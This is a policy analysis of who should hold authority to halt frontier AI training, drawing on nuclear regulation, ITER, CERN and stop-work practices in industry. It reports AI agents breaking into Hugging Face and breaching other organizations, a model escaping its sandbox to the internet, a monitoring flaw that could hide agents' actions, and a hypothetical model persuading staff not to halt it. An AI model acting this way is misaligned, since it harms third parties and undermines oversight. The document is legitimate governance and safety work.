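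| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's escape to the internet | 11 days at most | OpenAI's account, and an outside review of its internal systems |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether the model stayed within its authorized scope | Past the planned October release | OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Security problems in its training and testing | Several weeks | Anthropic's account |

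The first stop followed the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the platform. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

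OpenAI then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, some frontier training, including some for its Astra model, stopped for two weeks while engineers strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed paused for longer. OpenAI restarted the biggest on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

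Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that the pause was partial. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products were continuing in mid-August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads were still waiting for safer environments then, and that Astra was under the strictest controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety.

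OpenAI writes that "we paused" the training, which does not show whether the safety committee, the chief executive or the security team gave the order. This is a gap for anyone who wants an accountable decision-maker, because the public cannot tell which person to hold responsible, even if the company is accountable to its customers.

The September pause came after a model exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October.

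A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

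The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it concerned a release. The evidence came from tests done before the public could use the model, which is how a safety process should work. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The company disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, in a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

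### How well the managers decided

The managers' advantage was their detailed knowledge, which let OpenAI stop only the dangerous workloads, those that ran code or reached the internet. A board of outside experts would probably have needed the company's engineers to identify those workloads. The managers also accepted the consequences of stopping, which OpenAI described as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

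They were less good at stopping in time. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after agents had got out, and in July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely source. An advisory body might not have noticed sooner, but if its experts had reviewed the test environment beforehand and warned that agents could leave it, somebody would have had to explain in writing why the test should go ahead.

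The restarts raise more doubts than the stops, because OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its own conditions. It strengthened its network controls in August, but in September a configuration error still let a model reach the internet. The people who had made the repairs had overlooked a weakness in them. OpenAI caught and contained the model, so the incident does not show that restarting was reckless. The flaw that METR and Redwood found is more worrying in one respect, because managers rely on monitoring to decide whether a system is safe, and this flaw could have hidden the actions they most needed to see.

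These cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears much more about runs that companies stop than about runs that somebody wanted to stop but a manager allowed to continue. Four stops in one year are therefore weak evidence of how often managers make the right decision.

A joint lab's director might also feel less pressure to be careful than a company's managers. A company that breaks into another firm's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. International organizations usually have legal immunity, and the lab's main customers may be the states that own it. If the lab left the decision to the director, the council would have to apply the pressure that courts and customers put on a company.

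### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which keeps the decision with management and adds several checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints the four commitments. Each company will run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure the controls work, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent board committee will receive reports from everyone involved and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

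Covering training improves on a safety committee that can only delay launches. However, the commitments do not specify who may order a stop. Depending on its resolve, a committee could treat stopping a run as a form of remediation or accept a promise to fix the problem later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the arrangement self-regulation, and the text of the commitments says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

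The auditors are another difficulty. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

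The accord has no track record yet. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on board committees is weaker. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by the same date.

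A joint lab could adopt the same four layers fairly easily, with the council rather than the director choosing and paying the auditor. It would still need a deadline for answering the experts' advice, the rule that gives the US nuclear board its influence. Work would also have to wait for that answer, which the nuclear board's recommendations do not require.

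## The case for a regulator outside the lab

Supporters of an outside regulator think no charter can make a board inside the lab independent enough, whether the board has a veto or only advises. They argue that safety staff who share an employer, a mission and a workplace with the builders tend to adopt the builders' view of what counts as a serious problem, and that refusing a colleague's training run gets harder with each year of working together. They would give the power to stop a run to a separate institution that has its own staff and gains nothing when the lab succeeds.

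Most of the evidence comes from nuclear regulation. One fairly close parallel to a joint AI lab is a fusion reactor that China, Russia, the United States and others are building together under a French regulator.

### How nuclear power got separate regulators

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two jobs, promoting a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. In 1961 the AEC tried to separate them internally by having its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programmes. But the commissioners still had both jobs, and critics continued to accuse them of being lax about reactor safety and radiation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research, promotion and weapons work to an agency that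 later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress put private power companies under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but left most of the government's own weapons plants to the agency that ran them. When it later added outside oversight of those plants, it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises but does not regulate. A joint AI lab would also belong to governments, and they may be just as reluctant to let anyone else license their work.

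Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not explicitly require separate ministries, which left room for weak arrangements. Before the Fukushima accident, for example, Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Even so, a safety authority inside an AI lab would hardly meet the standard, because the lab exists to build and use the technology.

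INSAG, a group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17) in 2003. The report deals more with how regulators reach decisions than with where they appear on an organization chart. A legally separate regulator can still give in to pressure from industry or politicians if it lacks its own technical knowledge, secure funding or the habit of publishing its reasons.

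### A French regulator refuses permission

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache, in southern France. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which supply much of the machine as finished parts. French law would normally have limited force over an international organization like ITER. But as the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations* explains, Article 14 of the founding treaty requires the organization to observe French laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, among other fields.

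France authorized the ITER reactor in 2012. A year later its nuclear regulator, ASN, set several hold points, construction steps that ITER may not begin without ASN's consent. In this report's terms, each is a checkpoint with a veto. According to ASN's report for 2022, the third hold point covers assembling the reactor inside its cryostat, the large vacuum enclosure around it. ITER applied for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the application.

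A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) refused in a letter to ITER's director-general. Its objections included the following:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum its design had to allow for.
- The radiation maps did not show that workers' exposure would stay under control, partly because they did not properly account for materials that gradually become radioactive.
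- ITER had not finished designing the radiation shielding, whose weight affects the structure that supports the reactor.
- The model of the building left out recent design changes, an extreme earthquake and a defect that ITER already knew about, namely that the concrete base had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- Two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which the fusion reactions take place, had arrived with the wrong dimensions, so nobody could be sure that the planned methods of welding them and checking the welds would work.

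Fixing one of these problems could make another worse, since extra shielding to protect workers adds weight. In 2014 ASN let ITER pour the concrete under the reactor and asked it to show later, before installing the equipment, that the load would not be excessive. By 2022 ITER had poured the concrete but still had not shown this. An AI regulator that approved a training run on a promise of later tests could end up in the same position.

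ASN told ITER to finish the design, advised a thorough review with outside contributors, and asked for a complete new file. ASN never had to show that the reactor was dangerous, because the burden of proof was on ITER.

### What ITER did next

ITER described the refusal more mildly. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022), its head of safety and quality, wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" and that he hoped to provide the key answers within months. He explained that the hold point prevented ITER from welding the first two sections of the vessel together, a step it considered irreversible. ITER could still place a section in the assembly pit, and did so in May 2022. The members' council did not challenge ASN. According to the ITER Organization (2022), the council took note of the work on ASN's concerns at its next meeting and asked to be kept closely informed.

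Later that year ITER found cracks caused by corrosion in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which surround the vessel. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quotes the new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, as saying there was "no other solution" but to remove the section from the pit. ASN's inspectors meanwhile criticized ITER for a lack of safety culture in its handling of some manufacturing defects, including the vessel's wrong dimensions.

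In a new plan presented in 2024, ITER proposed to build its safety case in stages. It had difficulty providing a conclusive case for the reactor's whole life, because some of the evidence would come only from operating it. In its report for 2024, ASN calls this approach suitable for an exploratory project, but warns that the choices made at one stage might leave ITER unable to prove that the next is safe. The same approach might suit a joint AI lab that cannot write a full safety case for its most advanced models. Like ITER's members, the lab's members would have to accept the risk of paying for several stages and then failing to get permission for the one they wanted most.

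The hold point was still in force at the end of 2025. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, says that ITER must submit two files before it can start welding. It had already sent the file on radiation protection and the reactor's supports, and planned to send the file on the vessel in 2026. ITER also intended to make its formal application in 2026, according to the report for 2025 by ASNR, which France created that year by merging ASN with its technical support institute. Meanwhile, the lab has continued with work that does not need permission. OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reports that six of the nine modules were in the pit by October, with the last due in mid-2027.

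### How much the veto achieved

The refusal stood for years, even though some of the world's most powerful states backed the organization. No member had a vote on it, and the director could not override it. This is good evidence that a joint lab can accept an outside veto, at least when its members have agreed to one in the founding treaty.

It is harder to establish how much safer the veto made the reactor. In February 2022 the second section was still months from completion, so ITER would probably have discovered the corrosion before welding anything. ITER would also have had to repair the defects with or without a regulator. The best evidence in ASN's favor is the list of open design questions, which ITER had not answered when it asked for permission to go ahead.

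The veto may also lose some of its force over time. ITER now plans to place all nine sections in the pit and then weld them all at once. If ASNR refuses again once they are in place, the refusal will cost far more than it did in 2022. An AI lab could create similar pressure by buying processors and hiring staff for a training run while it waited for permission. A regulator can reduce this pressure by setting earlier checkpoints, though this requires more reviews.

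Some of the rules also did not fit the machine. France had classified the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category based on ordinary reactors, where coolant pressure is the main load. In ITER, electromagnetic forces matter much more. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) reports that ASNR agreed in April 2026 to exempt the vessel from the pressure rules while keeping it under nuclear safety oversight. Barabaschi had made this a priority soon after taking office in 2022. According to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council*, the members expect the change to save time and money. AI changes much faster than fusion engineering, so a regulator that needed four years to replace an unsuitable rule would spend much of its time enforcing outdated ones.

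### CERN writes its own rules

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, straddles the French-Swiss border. It writes its own safety rules, and its internal safety unit reports to the director-general. Under a 2010 tripartite agreement, the French and Swiss authorities help verify that CERN meets its radiation requirements. However, unlike ITER, CERN does not need a national nuclear licence for its activities.

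CERN's rules on hazardous chemicals make the people doing the work responsible for stopping it. If measurements show that exposure to a substance such as benzene or lead has exceeded the limit, the research group must stop work immediately and wait until protective measures are in place. After a serious accident, the director-general has three working days to decide whether it counts as a major safety incident. If it does, the director-general appoints investigators, who report within ten days. The director-general then has five days to convene a board that draws the final conclusions.

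This is much faster than ASN's one-year review, but it also lets the head of the organization under investigation decide whether to hold a special investigation and who conducts it. That may be acceptable for a chemical spill, because other people can see the injury or damage. An AI lab's director might have to decide whether a model's strange behaviour in a closed test was an incident at all, and hardly anyone outside the lab would know the question had come up.

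CERN also assessed the most extreme fears about its own work, that its Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes or an exotic form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Panels of scientists commissioned by CERN examined these fears in 2003 and 2008 and found no danger. CERN's council and its scientific committee endorsed the results, as did experts from the member states. CERN had an interest in finding no danger, but physicists elsewhere could check the main argument, that cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. AI developers have no such natural experiment, so outsiders would have to rely much more on the lab's own tests.

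### How a government can weaken its regulator

The NRC was long a standard example of an independent regulator. Its five commissioners have fixed terms, and the law allows the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since 2024 Congress and the President have considerably changed the commission's situation, although the 1974 separation of nuclear promotion from regulation is still law.

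The reformers had serious reasons to want faster licensing. The United States has completed very few reactors that it licensed after the 1970s, and supporters of nuclear power blamed slow and expensive reviews. The NRC also had little reason to hurry, since the public rarely blames a regulator for a delay. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The Act also included measures that could strengthen oversight. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports advanced reactors, lists special pay for staff and a recruitment programme for apprentices among the measures the NRC was carrying out. The Act also moved fusion away from rules written for reactors. According to the Organization of Agreement States, it introduced the term "fusion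 machine" and put such machines in the legal category of byproduct material.

President Trump went further in an executive order in May 2025. He complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission guarded against remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of its caution. He ordered the commission to reorganize, rewrite its regulations and decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner with four years left in his term, who said the President had given no cause. In an interim order in May, the Supreme Court had already allowed the President to keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued.

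An NRC commissioner who can lose her post over a refusal has a reason to avoid refusing projects the President wants. This doesn't prove that the NRC now approves unsafe reactors, and faster decisions may serve the public well if the old reviews were needlessly slow. ITER's members face a milder risk of political pressure on their regulator, because their treaty binds the lab to French law and France was free to reorganize its regulator in 2025. The members of a joint AI lab could ask for more protection, such as a treaty clause that lets them move the power to stop work to another body if the host state changes the rules for appointing or removing the regulator.

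### Proposals for an outside AI regulator

Several writers want to model an AI regulator on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which each frontier training run might eventually need advance approval from a national regulator, much as rocket launches do. The regulator could also block a model's deployment until it passed independent tests. An International AI Agency would harmonize the national systems and monitor whether countries complied.

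Belfield would enforce the agency's standards through the supply of AI chips. Only countries that met the standards could import the most advanced chips. This might work because many steps in the production chain involve just one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A threat to withhold chips could persuade a government to accept the rules, but it would do little to stop a lab from finishing a training run on machines it already had.

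Belfield's agency would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits while also developing safeguards and checking compliance. Congress ended a similar combination in 1974. Combining the two jobs makes diplomatic sense because countries are more willing to accept monitoring if they get something in return. The risk of combining them is smaller as long as national regulators make the licensing decisions. But if the agency gained the power to stop a joint lab, it would be regulating a project whose success would help its promotional work, so the members should then give the two jobs to different bodies.

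Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a stronger outside check. For models above a set amount of training compute, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. By early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies.

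The treaty proposals in their review set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The differences hardly matter for a joint lab, because even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeds all of them, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's estimate. Some proposals combine outside limits with a joint lab. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint lab to train models above 10²³ operations, and would allow nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Officials can enforce a fixed ceiling without judging whether a particular model is safe. But this one would limit the joint lab to models only slightly larger than GPT-4, so the states that paid for the lab would press to raise it.

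A body that decides case by case needs good evidence, but Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science and quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Their review also describes two approaches to the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. ITER's experience favors requiring evidence of safety when the regulator is outside the lab. ASN could refuse because the file was incomplete, whereas a regulator that had to prove danger would need to know more about the machine than its builders had told it.

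### The costs of distance

An outside regulator knows less about a lab than the lab's own staff. ASN had a year, expert support and many technical exchanges with ITER's staff, but still depended on ITER for much of its information. ITER itself detected the leaks that led to the discovery of the corrosion. In its report for that year, ASN stressed that it needed prompt and complete information from ITER, which suggests that ITER did not always provide it.

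Insiders also overlook things. After OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to its internal system, they found flaws in its monitoring that the company had missed. Distance is therefore less of a handicap for an outsider who can inspect the actual system than for one who only reads the lab's reports. But a regulator that inspects often and closely needs permanent staff on site, and over the years they may grow as close to the builders as an internal authority would.

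Speed is a more fundamental problem. A year is a reasonable time to examine a reactor that will take decades to build, but far too long to wait for a new permission for a model, let alone for an emergency stop. An outside regulator is much better suited to decisions that the lab can schedule in advance but cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights or welding the reactor vessel. A joint lab could therefore give an outside regulator the veto over releases and the largest training runs, and leave emergency stop orders to people inside the lab.

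Neutrality would be harder to secure for an AI lab than for ITER. France wanted ITER on its territory, so when its regulator delayed the project, nobody had much reason to suspect national favoritism. An AI lab's host state might have companies that compete with the lab, or an intelligence service that wants early access to its models. A refusal by the host's regulator would look like protectionism to the other members, and an approval might look like a favor to the host government. The problem is greatest in a plan like Forethought's, where the United States would dominate the lab. If the regulator were also American, the other members would gain little from having it outside the lab.

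Shared control by several countries' safety institutes would reduce this suspicion, but each institute answers to its own government. If any one institute could pause a run, its government could block the lab for commercial reasons, and if all had to agree, a single government could prevent a pause. A majority rule avoids both problems, as long as the institutes see the same evidence and publish their reasons.

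The European Commission is a founder of EFAI, the new European laboratory, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which may apply to what the laboratory releases. Unless the founders reassign one of these roles, the Commission will both sponsor the lab and regulate its models, much as the AEC did with reactors before 1974.

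## The case for letting any worker stop the work

When a training run starts to go wrong, the first person to notice is usually whoever is working on it, and in a large lab that is often somebody junior. A board or a regulator hears about it later and at second hand. Some writers on safety therefore think that everyone who does the work should have the right to stop it without waiting for a committee, and without being penalized if the stop proves unnecessary. Industry usually calls this right stop-work authority.

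### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

By the mid-1980s, many researchers who studied dangerous technology thought that complex operations under severe time pressure were bound to fail disastrously eventually. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied three apparent exceptions: a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. "High-reliability organization" became the term for an organization that does hazardous, complicated work every day and rarely has a serious accident.

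Much of the carrier ran on formal orders and salutes, as the researchers expected, but on the flight deck even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations at once. Events there can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

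Letting any worker stop the work is effective partly because many people check the same things. On an aircraft carrier, a landing aircraft catches a cable, and the crew must set the machinery behind the cable for that aircraft's weight and speed. A wrong setting can pull off the aircraft's hook or let the aircraft roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening to the settings over the ship's network for anything that departs from the routine. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one.

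An AI lab would find this hard to copy. A deck hand can spot a deviation because the Navy has landed aircraft hundreds of thousands of times and everyone knows what a normal landing looks like. Nobody has that kind of experience with a model more capable than any before it.

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) draws five principles from such observations. High-reliability organizations treat small lapses as symptoms of bigger trouble, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to expertise. Under the last principle, a decision moves around the organization until it reaches someone who knows about the particular problem, whatever that person's rank.

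The book's main example is the Cerro Grande fire, a planned burn in New Mexico in 2000 in which authority did not move. At three in the morning, the man in charge asked for fresh firefighters. The temporary dispatcher waited for a superior to arrive at seven. The dispatch office then refused to send a crew until someone declared that the fire had escaped, which was what the crew was supposed to prevent. By the time help arrived, the remaining firefighters had been working for almost 30 hours. Weick also warns against deferring too much. A legendary firefighter was on the mountain, and others may have been less watchful because they assumed he would catch any mistake. People at a lab with a few famous researchers could easily make the same assumption.

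It is hard to tell how much the right to stop contributed to safety on the carriers. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but the Navy also introduced angled decks, better landing aids and radar control after the Second World War. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered parts of larger organizations, and those parts were not necessarily representative.

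The 1987 article describes a danger that no deck hand could stop. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it is unready until very late. When it cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. A sailor who saw a fouled deck could halt a landing, but the decision to shorten the training came from much higher up. A technician in a joint lab would be in the same position if the council set a deadline that left too little time for testing.

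### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Hastings-Woodhouse offers Toyota's car factories as another model. Workers there can pull a cord, known as the andon cord, if they suspect a fault. She describes the pull as triggering an automatic stop, but in Toyota's usual arrangement there is a delay:

1. A worker notices a problem, such as a part that does not fit, and pulls the cord.
2. A tune plays, and a light on an overhead board, the andon, shows which workstation needs help.
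3. The team leader comes over while the line keeps moving.
4. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the team leader cancels the alarm and the line never stops.
5. If they do not, the line halts when the car reaches that point.

Pulling the cord is mainly a call for help, so a worker can do it without being sure that anything is wrong. The line will then stop unless somebody acts, so it won't keep running just because a team leader is busy or undecided.

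A lab could use the same rule for problems that develop slowly. A technician who suspected that the training data was corrupted might raise an alarm, giving the duty staff 20 minutes to investigate before the run paused automatically. That delay would be dangerous if a model was trying to reach an outside network. Toyota's wider principle, *jidoka*, is more useful in such cases because it also covers equipment that detects a fault and stops itself. OpenAI's training monitor works in much the same way.

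### Why workers stay silent

A right to stop work is common in industry, but workers often do not use it. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) reports on a survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy, of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. While 97% of respondents said company policy allowed them to stop unsafe work, respondents stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

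The employees rarely blamed their supervisors for their silence. About 25% said they usually kept quiet because the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% because it would make no difference. Both groups had some reason to think so, since people reacted defensively to 27% of interventions, angrily to 16%, and carried on anyway in about 21% of cases. Together, the figures imply that colleagues stopped only about three in ten of the unsafe acts they saw, and many of those resumed later.

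The RAD Group sells training in how to intervene, and the employees were describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may be inexact. The survey also asked mostly about correcting a colleague. Halting a training run on thousands of processors is a much bigger step, and people may well take it less often.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of observation at a water utility, including shifts with six repair crews. The crews stopped work often, usually by handing the job to a better-equipped crew, and hardly thought of this as a safety decision. Safety procedures seldom made them stop. If a crew could not follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same trouble, so stopping seemed pointless. Havinga told the podcast *The Safety of Work* that he had found only one case in which a rule led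 to a stop.

This study is small and covers work with familiar hazards, but it suggests that people stop more readily when they have somewhere to send the problem. An AI lab might give its technicians a standard way to move a suspicious model into a more isolated environment for another team to examine, which would be easier to ask for than a halt.

Training people to be assertive has had mixed results. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began teaching junior crew members to challenge captains, as part of a wider programme that Hastings-Woodhouse says revolutionized aviation safety. Havinga and colleagues are more sceptical. In the research they review, some courses made people readier to challenge a superior in training exercises, but studies had not found that the programmes as a whole improved safety. A real benefit could be hard to detect because serious air accidents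 are rare. Still, a lab should not assume that people who take a course in speaking up will do so on the job.

Their review also covers focus groups by Weber and colleagues, in which workers mentioned job security, experience and the reactions of others. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. But if the policy gives everyone a duty to stop dangerous work, managers can also use it to blame the workers on shift for any accident that follows.

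### The Deepwater Horizon crew

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of an oil well, and the resulting explosion killed 11 people. BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had policies that let anyone on board stop work.

The presidential commission on the disaster, which reported in 2011, describes a missed opportunity a few hours before the explosion. The crew was testing whether the cement at the bottom of the well would keep out oil and gas. They released the pressure in the drill pipe. It should then have stayed at zero, but it kept building back up. Someone suggested a harmless cause, which the commission later rejected. The crew repeated the test on another pipe, saw no flow there, and declared it a success even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. A separate federal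 investigation listed the failure to stop work, despite several warnings, among the causes of the blowout.

Fear of punishment does not explain this very well, because people who accept a reassuring explanation have no reason to use a right to stop. The commission also found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. AI developers have a similar problem when a dangerous-capability test gives an odd result, since there is usually an innocent explanation and often no agreed way to rule it out. NASA had claimed that any employee could stop a launch, but the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* found that this right was not real.

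In 2013 the US government made stop-work authority compulsory on offshore facilities in federal waters. The regulation requires operators to give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work, or to decline a task, when there is an imminent risk or danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops safely. Work can resume only when the individual with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing.

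The rule specifies who may stop work and who may restart it, which matters on a rig shared by several companies. If several facilities work together, the operator must name one person with authority over all of them. A joint lab that spreads a training run over three countries would need the same clarity. But the rule covers only imminent danger, and a model that quietly underperforms in its tests would not appear to pose one. The person who decides when to restart also works within the operation that loses money during the stoppage.

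### One duty officer and one hour

Hastings-Woodhouse adapts stop-work authority to a government AI project. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. They would need to contact only a duty officer, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of halting the run.

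Within an hour, the employee would have to justify the pause in a report to the internal audit and risk-monitoring teams. If the teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

This design addresses fairly well the reasons for staying silent in the RAD Group's survey. The employee does not have to confront the colleague who planned the run, and the pause takes effect whether or not that colleague agrees. The design would work only if the duty officer had no discretion to refuse a pause, because otherwise the officer would be in the same position as the dispatcher at Cerro Grande.

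The one-hour target is also demanding for the people who receive the report. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, the US system for sending critical intelligence to the President and other top officials, as a precedent for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still holds exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and a lab could practise its own emergency pauses in the same way.

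Many worries are less urgent, such as a suspicion that the tests are too easy. For these she proposes a separate dissent channel, modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three experts, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and could appeal against the result. Without such a channel, staff would have to choose between saying nothing and stopping the run.

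### Saboteurs, false alarms and divided loyalties

A worker with the power to stop a run could use it for a bad reason. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause, and the audit or risk-monitoring team would have to review the request quickly. Whether that is enough depends on how fast a model could escape control. She describes a speculative scenario in which a model makes itself vastly more capable within hours or even minutes. Because nobody can rule this out, she regards an immediate right to pause as the most cautious policy, and relies on senior approval after the first hour to limit sabotage.

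The events of 2026 were much slower. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a 20-minute review would hardly have mattered there. But a more capable model might act faster, and a short pause loses little time while guarding against that risk.

As a rough illustration, suppose a lab has 400 technical staff and each of them stops training with a false alarm once every four years. That makes 100 false alarms a year. If each stopped training for an hour, the lab would lose only about 1% of the year's training time. If each stopped it for a full day, the lab would lose more than a quarter. The lost time therefore depends much less on how often people are wrong than on how quickly somebody competent can check the alarm and restart the run.

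In a joint lab, some staff may be loyal to a home government that wants to slow the project down. Any one of them could pause the work, but under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules the pause would last only an hour unless others were persuaded. An employee who did this every day would stop work for about 4% of the time and would soon attract attention. The lab could also require new evidence before the same person paused the same run again.

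A government that wants the lab to go faster poses a different risk, because it might tell its nationals to keep quiet. Such a government would find it harder to defeat every worker's right to stop the work than to control a board. It would need only five compliant members to push an unsafe model through the seven-member board discussed earlier, but it would have to silence everyone who had seen the problem to prevent a stop. Mixing nationalities on every shift would make that very difficult. The lab's promise not to punish staff gives weaker protection to people on loan from a national ministry, because the ministry will decide on their next promotion after they go home.

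### Who decides on the restart

Even a right to stop work that was always respected would not replace a safety authority, because it doesn't settle who decides when work resumes. Without a separate body, that decision falls to the director, who has a deadline to meet. Employees who expected work to restart within the hour regardless of the evidence would soon conclude, like 20% in the survey, that speaking up made no difference. On carriers, a strong hierarchy supports the deck hand's freedom, and Rochlin and colleagues call formal rank the "lubricant" of the informal system. Sutcliffe similarly says in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, that reliability in hospitals and other organizations takes both top-down and bottom-up authority.

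Some decisions also have no worker close enough to stop them. A technician can see a model behaving strangely, but can't see that the lab has granted it eleven small permissions in a year that together amount to a large one. Only a body that follows the whole project is likely to notice this, and that body needs a veto or an effective right to advise.

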